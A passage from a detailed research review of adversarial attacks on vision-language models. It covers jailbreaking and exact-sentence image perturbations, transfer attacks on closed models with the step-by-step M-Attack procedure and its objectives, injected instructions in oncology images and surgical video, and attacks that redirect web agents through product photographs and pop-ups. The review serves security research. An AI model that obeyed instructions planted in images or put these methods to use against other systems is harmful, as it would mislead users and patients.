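| 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
| 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 10 |
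| 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |
| Text attack | 13.5 | 0 | 82 | not run |

Three of the four attacks go from almost no success to a high success rate when the limit on changes to the image rises from 2/255 to 4/255. The false-statement attack had no success at 4/255 and passed 80% only when the image could change without limit, so the figure in the paper's summary, over 80% for every attack type with small perturbations, overstates how well this attack works. The test also had 20 questions, so each one is worth five percentage points. Making a model recite a sentence seems much easier than making it answer consistently as if something false were true.

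The last row is relevant to the conjecture about text. A new text attack from the same year jailbroke the model more often than either the image limited to 4/255 or the image with no limit. The unlimited image seems to have overfitted to the agreeable opening words used in training, and the model did not answer the request after producing them. The conjecture was therefore largely right about jailbreaks, but images still did much better where every character of the output had to be correct.

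Bailey and colleagues also restricted the attacker to a square patch of the image, such as an advertisement in a screenshot. A patch covering about 7% of the image made the model output the exact sentence in 95% of cases if the patch stayed in one place. When its position varied, the patch had to cover about half the image.

### One image that weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues optimised a jailbreaking image, with no accompanying request, to raise the probability that the model would produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then paired the image with requests on other subjects. The idea comes from prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by optimising its input and leaving its weights unchanged. Optimising an image on a few examples of harmful text might similarly shift the model's general behaviour.

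They tested MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful requests and judged ten answers to each by hand. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, compliance with requests about violence and crime rose from 50% to 80%, although the 66 sentences did not deal with that subject. Compliance with requests for disinformation rose less, from 49% to 59%. A model that complies with half of such requests when shown an ordinary picture of a panda has weak safeguards to begin with, so the result for LLaVA on LLaMA-2, which had more thorough safety training, is more informative. On the 1,225 benchmark prompts, its share of toxic outputs rose from 9.2% to 52.3% under the strongest image attack.

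Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, replaced the fixed budget with a penalty. Their method minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\|x_{\text{adv}}-x\|_2^2 + c\,L_{\text{attack}}$$

where $n$ is the number of colour values and $c$ sets how much the attack counts relative to the image's fidelity. On BLIP-2, an open model from 2023, the share of toxic outputs on a standard set of prompts rose from 33.7% to 69.2%. Ordinary PGD reached 62.8% at 16/255 and 64.0% at 32/255. On MiniGPT-4 the new method raised the share from 28.0% to 66.4%.

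The paper's own measurements do not support its claim that the altered images are imperceptible. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, its example scored 0.47, between the PGD images at 16/255 (0.60) and 32/255 (0.31). The method made a modest gain of about five points over PGD at a comparable level of visible damage.

In a second test, with 150 questions about transport and GPT-5 as the judge, the share of harmful answers rose from 30% to 75% on BLIP-2 and from 47% to 85% on MiniGPT-4. These increases may overstate how often the attack broke safeguards. In the sample exchange that Mia and Amini print, BLIP-2 without the attack repeats the request instead of refusing it, so the altered image may have made the model more likely to answer at all.

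The university's news story, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), applies the findings to small models of the kind that small businesses use for accounting or customer service. The experiments tested two research models released in 2023, not business systems of this kind, and the finding that harmful answers "nearly doubled" comes from those two models. A business that uses a current open model would need to consult newer experiments.

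### Newer open models

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) attacked Qwen3-VL with a stricter definition of success than the 2023 papers used. The aim was to make the model report the content of a second image, such as a cat when the photograph showed a dog. In answers to three separate questions, the model had to name the cat as the main object, confirm that there was a cat and deny that there was a dog.

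Their attack ignores the text output. For each position in the image, it pulls the visual token towards the token that the target image produces at the same position:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\frac{1}{|S|\,N}\sum_{s\in S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\!\big(f_s^{(i)}(x+\delta),\, f_s^{(i)}(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions, and $S$ contains the four sequences of visual vectors that Qwen3-VL passes to its language model. On 469 pairs of images, the attack met all three conditions in 8.7% of cases at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. At 4/255 the model's output confirmed the target object in 80.6% of cases, so many of the failures had outputs that included both animals or a mixture of the two. Even a successful attack could leave traces of the original image, such as the target's cat lying on the sunlit steps from the dog's photograph. On video, the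 attack achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of cases at only 1/255.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on the text output, much as in 2023. Its success rate stayed at about 24% as the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255. This attack optimises the answer to one question and has no term that removes the dog, so the model named the cat when asked for the main object but often still reported a dog. Qwen3-VL would have looked fairly resistant if they had tested it only with this older attack.

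*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) attacks four models using gradients computed through the vision encoder alone. The encoder makes up between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters, so the attack takes little compute. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it changed the meaning of the description in at least 93% of cases for every model. Steering the description towards a randomly chosen second image succeeded much less often, from about 2% of cases for Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% for Granite-Vision. The paper describes the perturbations as imperceptible, but the budgets ran from 13 to 51 brightness steps, well above the range the other attacks use.

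Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks. That seems premature, because they ran a single method for 50 steps, and the success rate on OpenFlamingo depended strongly on the number of steps. Their attack also had little success on Qwen2.5-VL, working in 9.2% of cases with a budget of 13 steps. The token-by-token attack of Zhang and colleagues reached 33.0% on a model of the same family, with a budget of four steps and a stricter test. The image pairs differed and the model sizes may have too, but much of the apparent resistance probably came from the weaker attack.

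How damaging an attack looks also depends on what is measured. *PA-Attack* (2026), which likewise needs only the encoder, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on a benchmark of questions about real-world photographs from 73.3% to 57.0% at 8/255, and that of InternVL2-8B from 62.5% to 43.4%. These losses are serious but far from total. *Mind the Spike* (2026) describes attacks that switch certain unusually large values inside the network on or off. It counts an attempt as successful if the internal value changes, even if the model's answer is still correct. With changes to the image of about one brightness step, the attacks succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts on seven models from recent open families, and in 66 of 101 attempts on InternVL3.5-38B.

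Scale alone does not seem to make models more robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* cites 2024 experiments on LLaVA and other models in which neither higher image resolution nor a larger language model improved resistance to PGD.

### The distance to a closed product

All these experiments establish a worst case, under conditions that a product may not offer attackers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, fed the altered image to the model uncompressed and at the resolution they had optimised for. They say that their budgets cover only what is needed to replace the content, and exclude whatever more a usable attack would require.

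Attacks are often far less successful without access to the target's gradients. The exact-sentence images of Bailey and colleagues had no success when transferred from LLaVA to BLIP-2, and optimising one image on two models at once did not make it work on a third. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) found a significant drop in success in every case when jailbreaking images were transferred between Qwen3-VL and Llama-4-Scout, and attributes it to differences in architecture and training. A high white-box success rate therefore cannot be used to estimate the risk to a closed product such as ChatGPT. It is much more relevant to a company that runs an open model unchanged, because an attacker can download the same weights and test images on them for as long as necessary.

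## Experiments that carry attacks from open models to closed ones

Attacks computed on open surrogate models transfer best to closed models when they are designed to make the model describe an image the attacker chose instead of the real one. The best of these attacks now succeed against the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 60% to 99% of tests, although the tests use a loose standard of success.

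### How a transfer attack works

Suppose the attacker has a photograph of a dog and wants a closed model to report a train. An encoder such as CLIP can summarise a whole picture in a single vector, called its embedding, and pictures with similar content have similar embeddings. The attacker changes the dog photograph until its embedding is close to that of a picture of a train. With one surrogate encoder $f$, the objective is

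$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

The attacker hopes that the closed model's encoder, which probably learned from similar pictures, will also mistake the dog for a train. However, a perturbation fitted to one encoder may depend on quirks that no other encoder shares. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reduce this dependence with several surrogates and random crops. Their method, M-Attack, uses three CLIP encoders that divide an image into squares of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. It repeats the following procedure 300 times:

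1. Cut a random piece covering at least half of the altered photograph and enlarge it to full size. Do the same with the target picture.
2. Compute the embeddings of both pieces with each surrogate and average the cosine similarities.
3. Take one PGD step that raises this average.

The attacker then submits the finished image to the closed model, without having sent it any earlier queries. In symbols, with random crops $T_s$ and $T_t$ and $m$ surrogates, the objective becomes

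$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T_s,T_t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(T_s(x+\delta)),\, f_j(T_t(x_{\text{target}}))\big)\right]$$

Without the crops, the altered image came closer to the target in the surrogates' embeddings but misled closed models least often, because the attack had overfitted to its surrogates. With crops, many pieces of the image must each resemble the target, so a pattern that works in only one position is of little use. Cropping the altered image was essential, but cropping the target made little difference. Using one surrogate instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

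### From Bard to GPT-4o

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced embedding matching against multimodal models in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. Their attack, AttackVLM, used CLIP and a similar encoder, BLIP, as surrogates. They found that matching the embedding of a target image works better than matching the embedding of a target sentence.

In the same year, Dong, Chen and colleagues attacked Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, in *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They used several surrogates and chose perturbations that keep working when the surrogate changes slightly. Bard misdescribed 22% of their images, counting any wrong description, and rejected another 5%.

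*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to generate the perturbation instead of optimising each image separately. Li and colleagues found that its images have a repetitive pattern that is easy to notice. They compared all these methods on 100 images at a budget of 16/255. An attack succeeded if the closed model's description was sufficiently similar to its description of the target picture. The success rates in percent were:

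| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, best surrogate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dong and colleagues | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| AnyAttack | 42 | 48 | 23 |
| M-Attack | 95 | 78 | 29 |

The difference between 2% and 95% on GPT-4o came entirely from better attacks, since the model was the same.

An attacker without access to the model still needs a larger perturbation. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded in 26% of cases at 4/255, 82% at 8/255 and 95% at 16/255. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded in 1%, 5% and 29% at the same sizes. With full access to OpenFlamingo, Schlarmann and Hein made the model output a specific short sentence word for word in every case at 4/255.

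Even a failed targeted attack can make the answer worse. When Dong and colleagues' attack failed on Gemini 2.0, 75% of the descriptions were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The success rates in the table do not include this damage.

Models that reason before answering were no safer. M-Attack succeeded in 94% of cases on OpenAI's o1, for example. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text and share their visual components with ordinary models. If so, the reasoning starts from an image the model has already misread.

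### The newest closed models

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced an unexpected weakness in M-Attack to its random crops. Even when two successive crops share most of their pixels, the gradients on those pixels point in almost unrelated directions. With the target fixed and a 60% overlap between crops, the cosine similarity of the gradients was below 0.1. The encoders divide each crop into a fixed grid, so a small shift changes the contents of every square. As a result, many of M-Attack's steps partly undo one another.

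The improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops before each step. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one crop's gradient and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the errors of different crops, the variance of the average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

For ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.19$\sigma^2$, less than a fifth of the original. M-Attack-V2 also replaces the heavy cropping of the target with two extra pictures of similar content, carries gradients over from earlier steps, and uses four CLIP encoders instead of three.

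Zhao and colleagues tested it on current models, again with 100 pairs of images at 16/255. The second-to-last column of the table gives the results of M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates, the image encoder DINOv2 and the small open multimodal model InternVL3-1B. The last column gives the share of cases in which the standard version led to a description containing every keyword of the target picture. All figures are percentages.

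| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | With two more surrogates | All keywords, standard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 73 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 75 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 99 | 48 |

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are the newest closed models in any of the transfer experiments. M-Attack-V2 did better than earlier attacks on GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, every transfer attack tested on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol was weak.

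With 100 image pairs, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The paper gives 60% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra in its main comparison and 68% in a table on each component's contribution. In that table, removing the gradients carried over from earlier steps raised the rate to 70%, a difference well within the margin of error. Removing the average over crops lowered the rate by 11 points on GPT-6 Astra and 14 on GPT-6 Luna, which is better evidence that averaging helps.

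Newer models are not consistently harder to mislead. M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two papers used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain why the results for the two vendors moved in opposite directions.

*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the same decline among OpenAI's small models with a different kind of test. It altered a picture and its caption together and asked the model whether they matched. An older attack called SGA succeeded in 69% of cases on both GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, but in only 33% on GPT-5 nano and 47% on GPT-5 mini. These rates may include ordinary mistakes, because a model can also reject some unaltered pairs.

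### Where to put the perturbation

M-Attack chooses its crops at random, so it may use up the budget in parts of the image that matter little to the answer. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGA, an attack that chooses the regions in advance. SAGA has the open model Qwen3-VL-8B describe the original photograph and records its attention, the weight the model gives each part of the image while writing. It first alters the regions with the most attention, then moves in ten stages to progressively larger parts of the image. At every step, it pulls the altered region's embedding towards that of a target sentence, averaged over the three encoders that M-Attack uses.

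With 1,000 images at 16/255, SAGA succeeded in 68% of cases on GPT-4.1, 59% on Grok 4 Fast, 52% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% on GPT-5 mini and 35% on Gemini 3 Pro. M-Attack succeeded in between 22% and 57% of cases on the same models. SAGA also altered the images slightly less than M-Attack did.

The attention map seems to explain only a small part of SAGA's improvement over M-Attack. Moving through the image in stages appears to matter more. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, M-Attack succeeded in 36% of cases and SAGA in 52%. When Kwak and colleagues kept SAGA's ten stages but changed how the regions were chosen, the success rate was 47% with random regions and 46% with the regions that had the least attention. When they kept the attack on a single high-attention region, the success rate fell to 31%.

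Kwak and colleagues also tested the method from *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), which looks for one perturbation that works on many images and encoders. It succeeded in at most 1% of cases on every model. The comparison does not look fair, because the average change in the X-Transfer images was 0.20 of the full brightness range, more than three times the largest change that a budget of 16/255 allows for any value. Kwak and colleagues must have run X-Transfer under different conditions from the other attacks, so the near-zero rates are weak evidence of how the method performs when used as its designers intended.

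AnyAttack's success rate here was 7% on GPT-4.1, much lower than the 42% on GPT-4o in the comparison by Li and colleagues, partly because of a stricter definition of success.

### What counts as success

Most of these papers use a language model to judge whether an attack has worked. Li and colleagues have the closed model describe the altered image and the target picture, then have a language model score how similar the two descriptions are. They count a score above 0.3 as success. If the target shows a child eating cake and the closed model describes the altered image as a child playing in a garden, the attack may pass even though the description misses most of the target's content.

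Li and colleagues recognised this problem and added a test with keywords people had chosen for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions of M-Attack's images matched at least a quarter of the keywords in 82% of cases, at least half in 54%, and all of them in 13%. Their headline 95% therefore refers to broad resemblance. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) retested M-Attack on GPT-4o with a required similarity of 0.9. M-Attack succeeded in only 4.7% of cases, and the paper's own method, FOA-Attack, succeeded in 11.2%.

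Kwak and colleagues require a score above 0.5 in their main results and also report other thresholds. Their success rates in percent show how much the choice matters:

| Attack and target | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 36 | 23 | 12 |
| SAGA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 52 | 37 | 19 |
| M-Attack, Grok 4 Fast | 64 | 44 | 32 | 17 |
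| SAGA, Grok 4 Fast | 76 | 59 | 45 | 27 |

The choice of threshold can change the success rate by a factor of four for the same set of answers. The ranking of the two attacks stays the same, so these tests are more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating how often a real attacker would succeed.

The threshold of 0.3 is low, but unrelated descriptions don't seem to pass it very often. AttackVLM, which barely affects the closed models, scored between 0% and 2% in Li and colleagues' tests. The inflation comes mainly from partial matches. Chance matches are a larger problem in keyword tests with a low requirement. X-Transfer scored 3% to 4% at the judge's similarity threshold of 0.3 but matched a quarter of the keywords in 18% to 24% of cases, probably because words such as "man" or "street" fit many pictures.

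Very strict thresholds may instead count successful attacks as failures. Two correct descriptions of the same picture can mention different details, so they might not reach a similarity of 0.9. The right standard also depends on the harm. If the model has to notice a weapon in a photograph, the attacker only needs the description to omit it, and a test for resemblance to a particular target would miss many dangerous failures.

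Some of the published figures also contradict each other. Kwak and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5 mini in 35% of cases with a threshold of 0.5 but only 24% with a threshold of 0.3. Both figures can't be right if they come from the same answers and scores, because every answer that scores above 0.5 also scores above 0.3. The figures for GPT-5 mini probably overstate SAGA's lead at some thresholds. In the newest results, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol both as a target and as the judge of all targets, including itself. A judge from another vendor and a sample checked by people would make those results more convincing.

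The newest models look much less vulnerable under a stricter test. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) requires a similarity of 0.8 for an attack to count as successful. By that measure, M-Attack succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5.4, 5.7% on Gemini 3.1 and 13.2% on Claude 4.7. The paper's own PRAF-Attack reached 17.7%, 25.5% and 30.7% on the same models, though it used five surrogates instead of M-Attack's three, which may explain part of the improvement. Even at these rates, an attacker who can try several images against a product has a realistic chance of succeeding with one of them.

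### Changing one detail

Replacing the whole content of a picture is often a poor attack, because a user or another program may notice that the answer is unrelated to the scene. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, tried to change one answer and leave the others intact. For example, the model should wrongly call a person's coat blue but still describe the street correctly.

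Their attack uses a connector called the Q-Former, which condenses an image into 32 vectors that capture different parts of its content. They use a version that has learned to relate pictures to text but has not yet been adapted to any particular language model. This makes it less likely that the perturbation depends on one language model. The attack raises the match between the image and the false answer, while another part of the objective keeps most of the vectors close to their original values:

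$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum_{i\in R}\big\|q_i(x+\delta)-q_i(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th vector, $R$ contains the 29 vectors least related to the false answer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack protects the other content.

At 8/255, this attack produced the specified false answer in 52% to 86% of cases on five open models, compared with 16.6% on the closed model GPT-4 and 8.2% on Gemini 2.5, also closed. Without the protection term, the closed-model rates were 15.0% and 10.6%. The closed-model rates are low next to M-Attack's, but the budget is half as large and the test is much harder to pass by chance, since the answer must match a particular false claim. GPT-4 still answered 93% of the unrelated questions correctly.

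Cao and colleagues describe all these tests as black-box, but in the open-model tests the surrogate contained the same vision encoder as the target, so those results apply to an attacker who already knows the target's encoder. The closed-model results are better evidence of transfer. The large gap between the open-model and closed-model results suggests that sharing an encoder helps the attacker a great deal.

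*ADVEDM* (2025) applies the same idea to models that control vehicles and robots. These models compare what they see with a description of their task before choosing an action. If an attack makes a model see a beach instead of a road, the model tends to report an error and do nothing. An attack that hides one pedestrian from the model and leaves the rest of the road intact can lead to a valid but dangerous answer.

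To remove an object, the attack finds the image squares whose vectors best match the object's name and moves those vectors towards the vectors of blank squares. It keeps the vectors of all other squares, and the attention they receive, close to their original values. To add an object, it does much the same with a patch of background and a reference picture. On five open models, removal succeeded in 77% of cases and addition in 70%. Removal left about two thirds of the other content intact, compared with 11% for a standard attack on the whole image. In driving and robot tasks, the attacks succeeded in over 70% and 64% of cases.

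In these experiments, too, the attacker has the target's own encoder. The paper justifies this on the grounds that developers usually take a public encoder and leave it unchanged. This is true of LLaVA-1.5 but not of Qwen3-VL. The high success rates show that systems with a known, unmodified encoder are at risk, but they do not apply to closed systems.

### Do jailbreaking images transfer?

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, appears to contradict the success of M-Attack and its successors. Working with more than 40 open models, they optimised jailbreaking images on single models and on groups of models. The images jailbroke the models used for the optimisation but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

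In these experiments, attacks transferred partially in only two situations: between models with the same starting weights and slightly different training data, and between versions of one model saved at different points in its training. Optimising an attack on a larger group of models very similar to the target also improved transfer considerably.

The conflict becomes much smaller once the goals are separated. Jain and colleagues write the jailbreaking objective in a form of its own:

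$$\max_{\delta}\ P\big(\text{forbidden content appears in } F(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

This objective contains no target picture. M-Attack relies on the fact that every useful multimodal model has learned to recognise a train, so surrogates and closed models are likely to agree about which images look like one. Training does not teach different models to stop refusing in response to the same odd pattern of pixels, so a pattern that an attacker finds for one model can't be expected to work on others.

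The results with shared encoders support this explanation. When the surrogate and the target had the same encoder, Cao and colleagues could often change what the target reported, but Schaeffer and colleagues could not reliably transfer a jailbreak. If encoder similarity were all that mattered, both attacks should have worked.

But refusals are probably not the whole explanation, because the exact-sentence images of Bailey and colleagues also failed to transfer, and they had no refusals to overcome. The researchers optimised both those images and the jailbreaks through the text output of a complete model, whereas M-Attack matches embeddings, averages over crops and never uses a language model. The two lines of research therefore differ in method as well as in goal. Separating these explanations would require pursuing both goals with the same surrogates, budget and crops, which none of these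 experiments did.

AttackVLM succeeded only 2% of the time on GPT-4o, but M-Attack did much better, so a better method might also produce jailbreaks that transfer. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues varied many more factors than a single failed attack does, and the lack of transfer even between models with matching parts suggests a real obstacle. For now, there is strong evidence that perturbations can change how a closed model interprets an image, but only weak evidence that they can jailbreak it.

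This offers little reassurance to developers who fine-tune an open model, because their product may closely resemble a model that anyone can download. Jailbreaking images transferred partially between closely related models, so an image computed on the original may also work on the product.

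## Controlled tests with text and instructions placed in images

Pixel perturbations transfer poorly between models unless the attacker designs them to transfer. A sentence written in an image requires neither gradients nor a surrogate model. It can work on any model that reads text in images, and developers train nearly all multimodal models to do so.

### Why written words can mislead a model

Suppose a user asks whether a loading bay is empty, and the photograph includes a sheet of paper with the words "this bay is empty". The letters reach the language model as visual tokens like any others, and it has learned from documents and signs to recover words from them. It computes the probability of each token $y_i$ of its answer as

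$$p(y_i \mid \mathbf{H}_v, \mathbf{H}_q, y_{<i})$$

where $\mathbf{H}_v$ is the sequence of visual tokens and $\mathbf{H}_q$ the tokens of the user's question. The sentence on the paper is part of $\mathbf{H}_v$, so it can raise the probability of "yes" just as a view of an empty floor would.

The model may be able to detect that the words came from a picture, but the picture doesn't show who wrote them or whether the user wants the model to follow them. Ignoring all text in images would not be a good rule, since people photograph worksheets and ask the model to do the exercises. This also makes it hard to build a defence that separates instructions from content.

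Jain and colleagues trace prompt injection to the same instruction-following ability that makes these models useful. But a model that never followed instructions in images could still treat a false caption as true, so solving one problem would not necessarily solve the other.

Attackers also try to jailbreak models with images of text. But *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that forbidden requests succeeded less often as images than as ordinary text on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about equally often on two other models.

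### Typographic attacks on CLIP

The first attacks of this kind were on CLIP, which matches images to descriptions and cannot follow instructions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls them typographic attacks and credits Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, with noticing that CLIP was learning to read and with proposing the attacks. One picture in the paper shows a meerkat with the word "iPod" laid over it eight times. CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat".

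The explanation is that some of the network's individual units, or neurons, respond to a concept in several forms. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, one neuron responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Dollar signs on a photograph of a dog could therefore make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words often fooled CLIP too, so an attacker needed only pen and paper.

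Later attacks made the text less conspicuous or better suited to the scene. *QuISE* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which a multimodal model wrote the misleading text for each picture. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, SceneTAP, that matches the font, style and position of the text to its surroundings. SceneTAP's text still misled models after researchers printed and photographed it.

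### Instructions on medical images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2025) tested whether a printed instruction could make a model overlook cancer. The study used one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, with three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue microscopy.

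The user asked the model to describe the image, and the injected instruction was to name the organ but call it healthy. The researchers wrote this instruction in the prompt, in the image, or in another image sent beforehand. A physician judged whether each answer missed the lesion. If the model openly stated that it was ignoring the pathology as instructed, the answer did not count as a miss.

They tested four models between June and September 2024, with three runs of each variation. The shares of answers that missed the lesion were:

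| Model | No injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues count only the increase over the clean miss rate as the attack's success, which is sensible because Reka Core missed two lesions in five without any attack. The miss rates with injection combine all three ways of delivering the instruction, so they do not isolate the effect of text in the image. In separate results, typed and printed instructions both did harm in most cases, and an instruction in the preceding image did less harm. The paper counts 594 attacks, but its sample sizes for the miss rates add up to 509. All the attacks use the same 18 images.

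GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many lesions when the injected text was low-contrast, and so hard for people to see, as when it was high-contrast. Low contrast reduced the miss rate from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 14% is below Claude 3 Opus's miss rate without any injection, so the model probably could not read the faint text. If so, a version with better vision might be easier to attack.

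A reminder in the prompt to act ethically reduced the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other three models. Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content did not protect them either.

### False findings in surgical video

Two of the same researchers took part in a follow-up on video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used 100 short clips and eight kinds of task, such as detecting bleeding, polyps or a surgical sponge. They assume an attacker who can alter the video between the endoscope and the model. The models' accuracy depended on how long the misleading text stayed on screen:

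| Model | No attack | Text at the start | Text at the end | Text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 59% | 16% |

Text shown only briefly usually did less damage, perhaps because it appears in few of the frames a model receives. But brief text at the start still lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 31 percentage points.

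A smaller test used overlays that made false claims about bleeding. On ten clips without bleeding, an overlay reporting bleeding reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%. On ten clips with bleeding, an overlay denying it reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, and text disguised as device information reduced it by the same amount. The disguised text had less effect on the other three models.

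The researchers also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. These assessments became less accurate under attack, and the researchers conclude that the text disrupts perception rather than just overriding the verdict. That is possible, but a model could also write its assessments to fit a verdict it has taken from the overlay. Assessing the blood first raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% and lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%, but with ten clips, neither change is strong evidence.

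### Web agents and altered product photographs

An agent is a model that acts through software. In the simplest kind, a program repeatedly takes a screenshot, the model chooses a click or keystroke, and the program carries it out. An attacker usually controls only part of the screen, such as an advertisement or a product photograph, but a successful attack makes the agent take an action, not just give a wrong answer.

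Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, created 200 attack tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. In a typical case, a user wants the agent to find a suitable product, and a dishonest seller wants it to choose the seller's product. The researchers selected tasks that an agent based on GPT-4V had completed without an attack. They started each test on the page with the attacker's content, so the success rates apply to agents that have already encountered the attack.

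The simplest attack added a sentence to the seller's own listing and needed no gradients. It achieved the attacker's goal in 40% of cases when GPT-4o controlled the agent. The agent received the sentence as text alongside the screenshot, so the result is a baseline for attacks through images.

In those attacks, the seller could change only his product photograph, which filled less than 5% of the page, and could change each colour value by at most 16/256. Some agents use a small open model, called a captioner, to describe each picture to the main model in words. Wu and colleagues used PGD on the captioner to make its caption contain the attacker's message, and succeeded for 92% of captions. The main model thus received a perturbation that people cannot read as an ordinary written instruction. GPT-4o then carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of cases and GPT-4V in 67%.

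Without an open captioner, the attacker had to compute the perturbation on CLIP models and rely on it transferring to the target model. The success rate was 19% when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% when it had no captions. In a simplified test, this attack succeeded in 55% of cases when the picture was relatively large and had no other description, but in 13% when the picture was small and had a correct description beside it. An agent that sees one product photograph at a time may therefore be more vulnerable than one that sees a crowded page.

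Some agents use a second model to check the first one's work. Adding this check reduced the captioner attack's success from 31% to 25% when the checker received a clean caption, but increased it to 36% when the checker received the attacked caption too. The checker sometimes approved actions that served the attacker and rejected legitimate ones.

### Pop-ups that people would ignore

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, placed conspicuous pop-ups on the screen, each with an instruction to click. They tested this attack, which uses no gradients, on 50 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a test environment for computer agents, and 72 web tasks from VisualWebArena. Across five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agents clicked the pop-up in an average of 86% of the steps where one was present.

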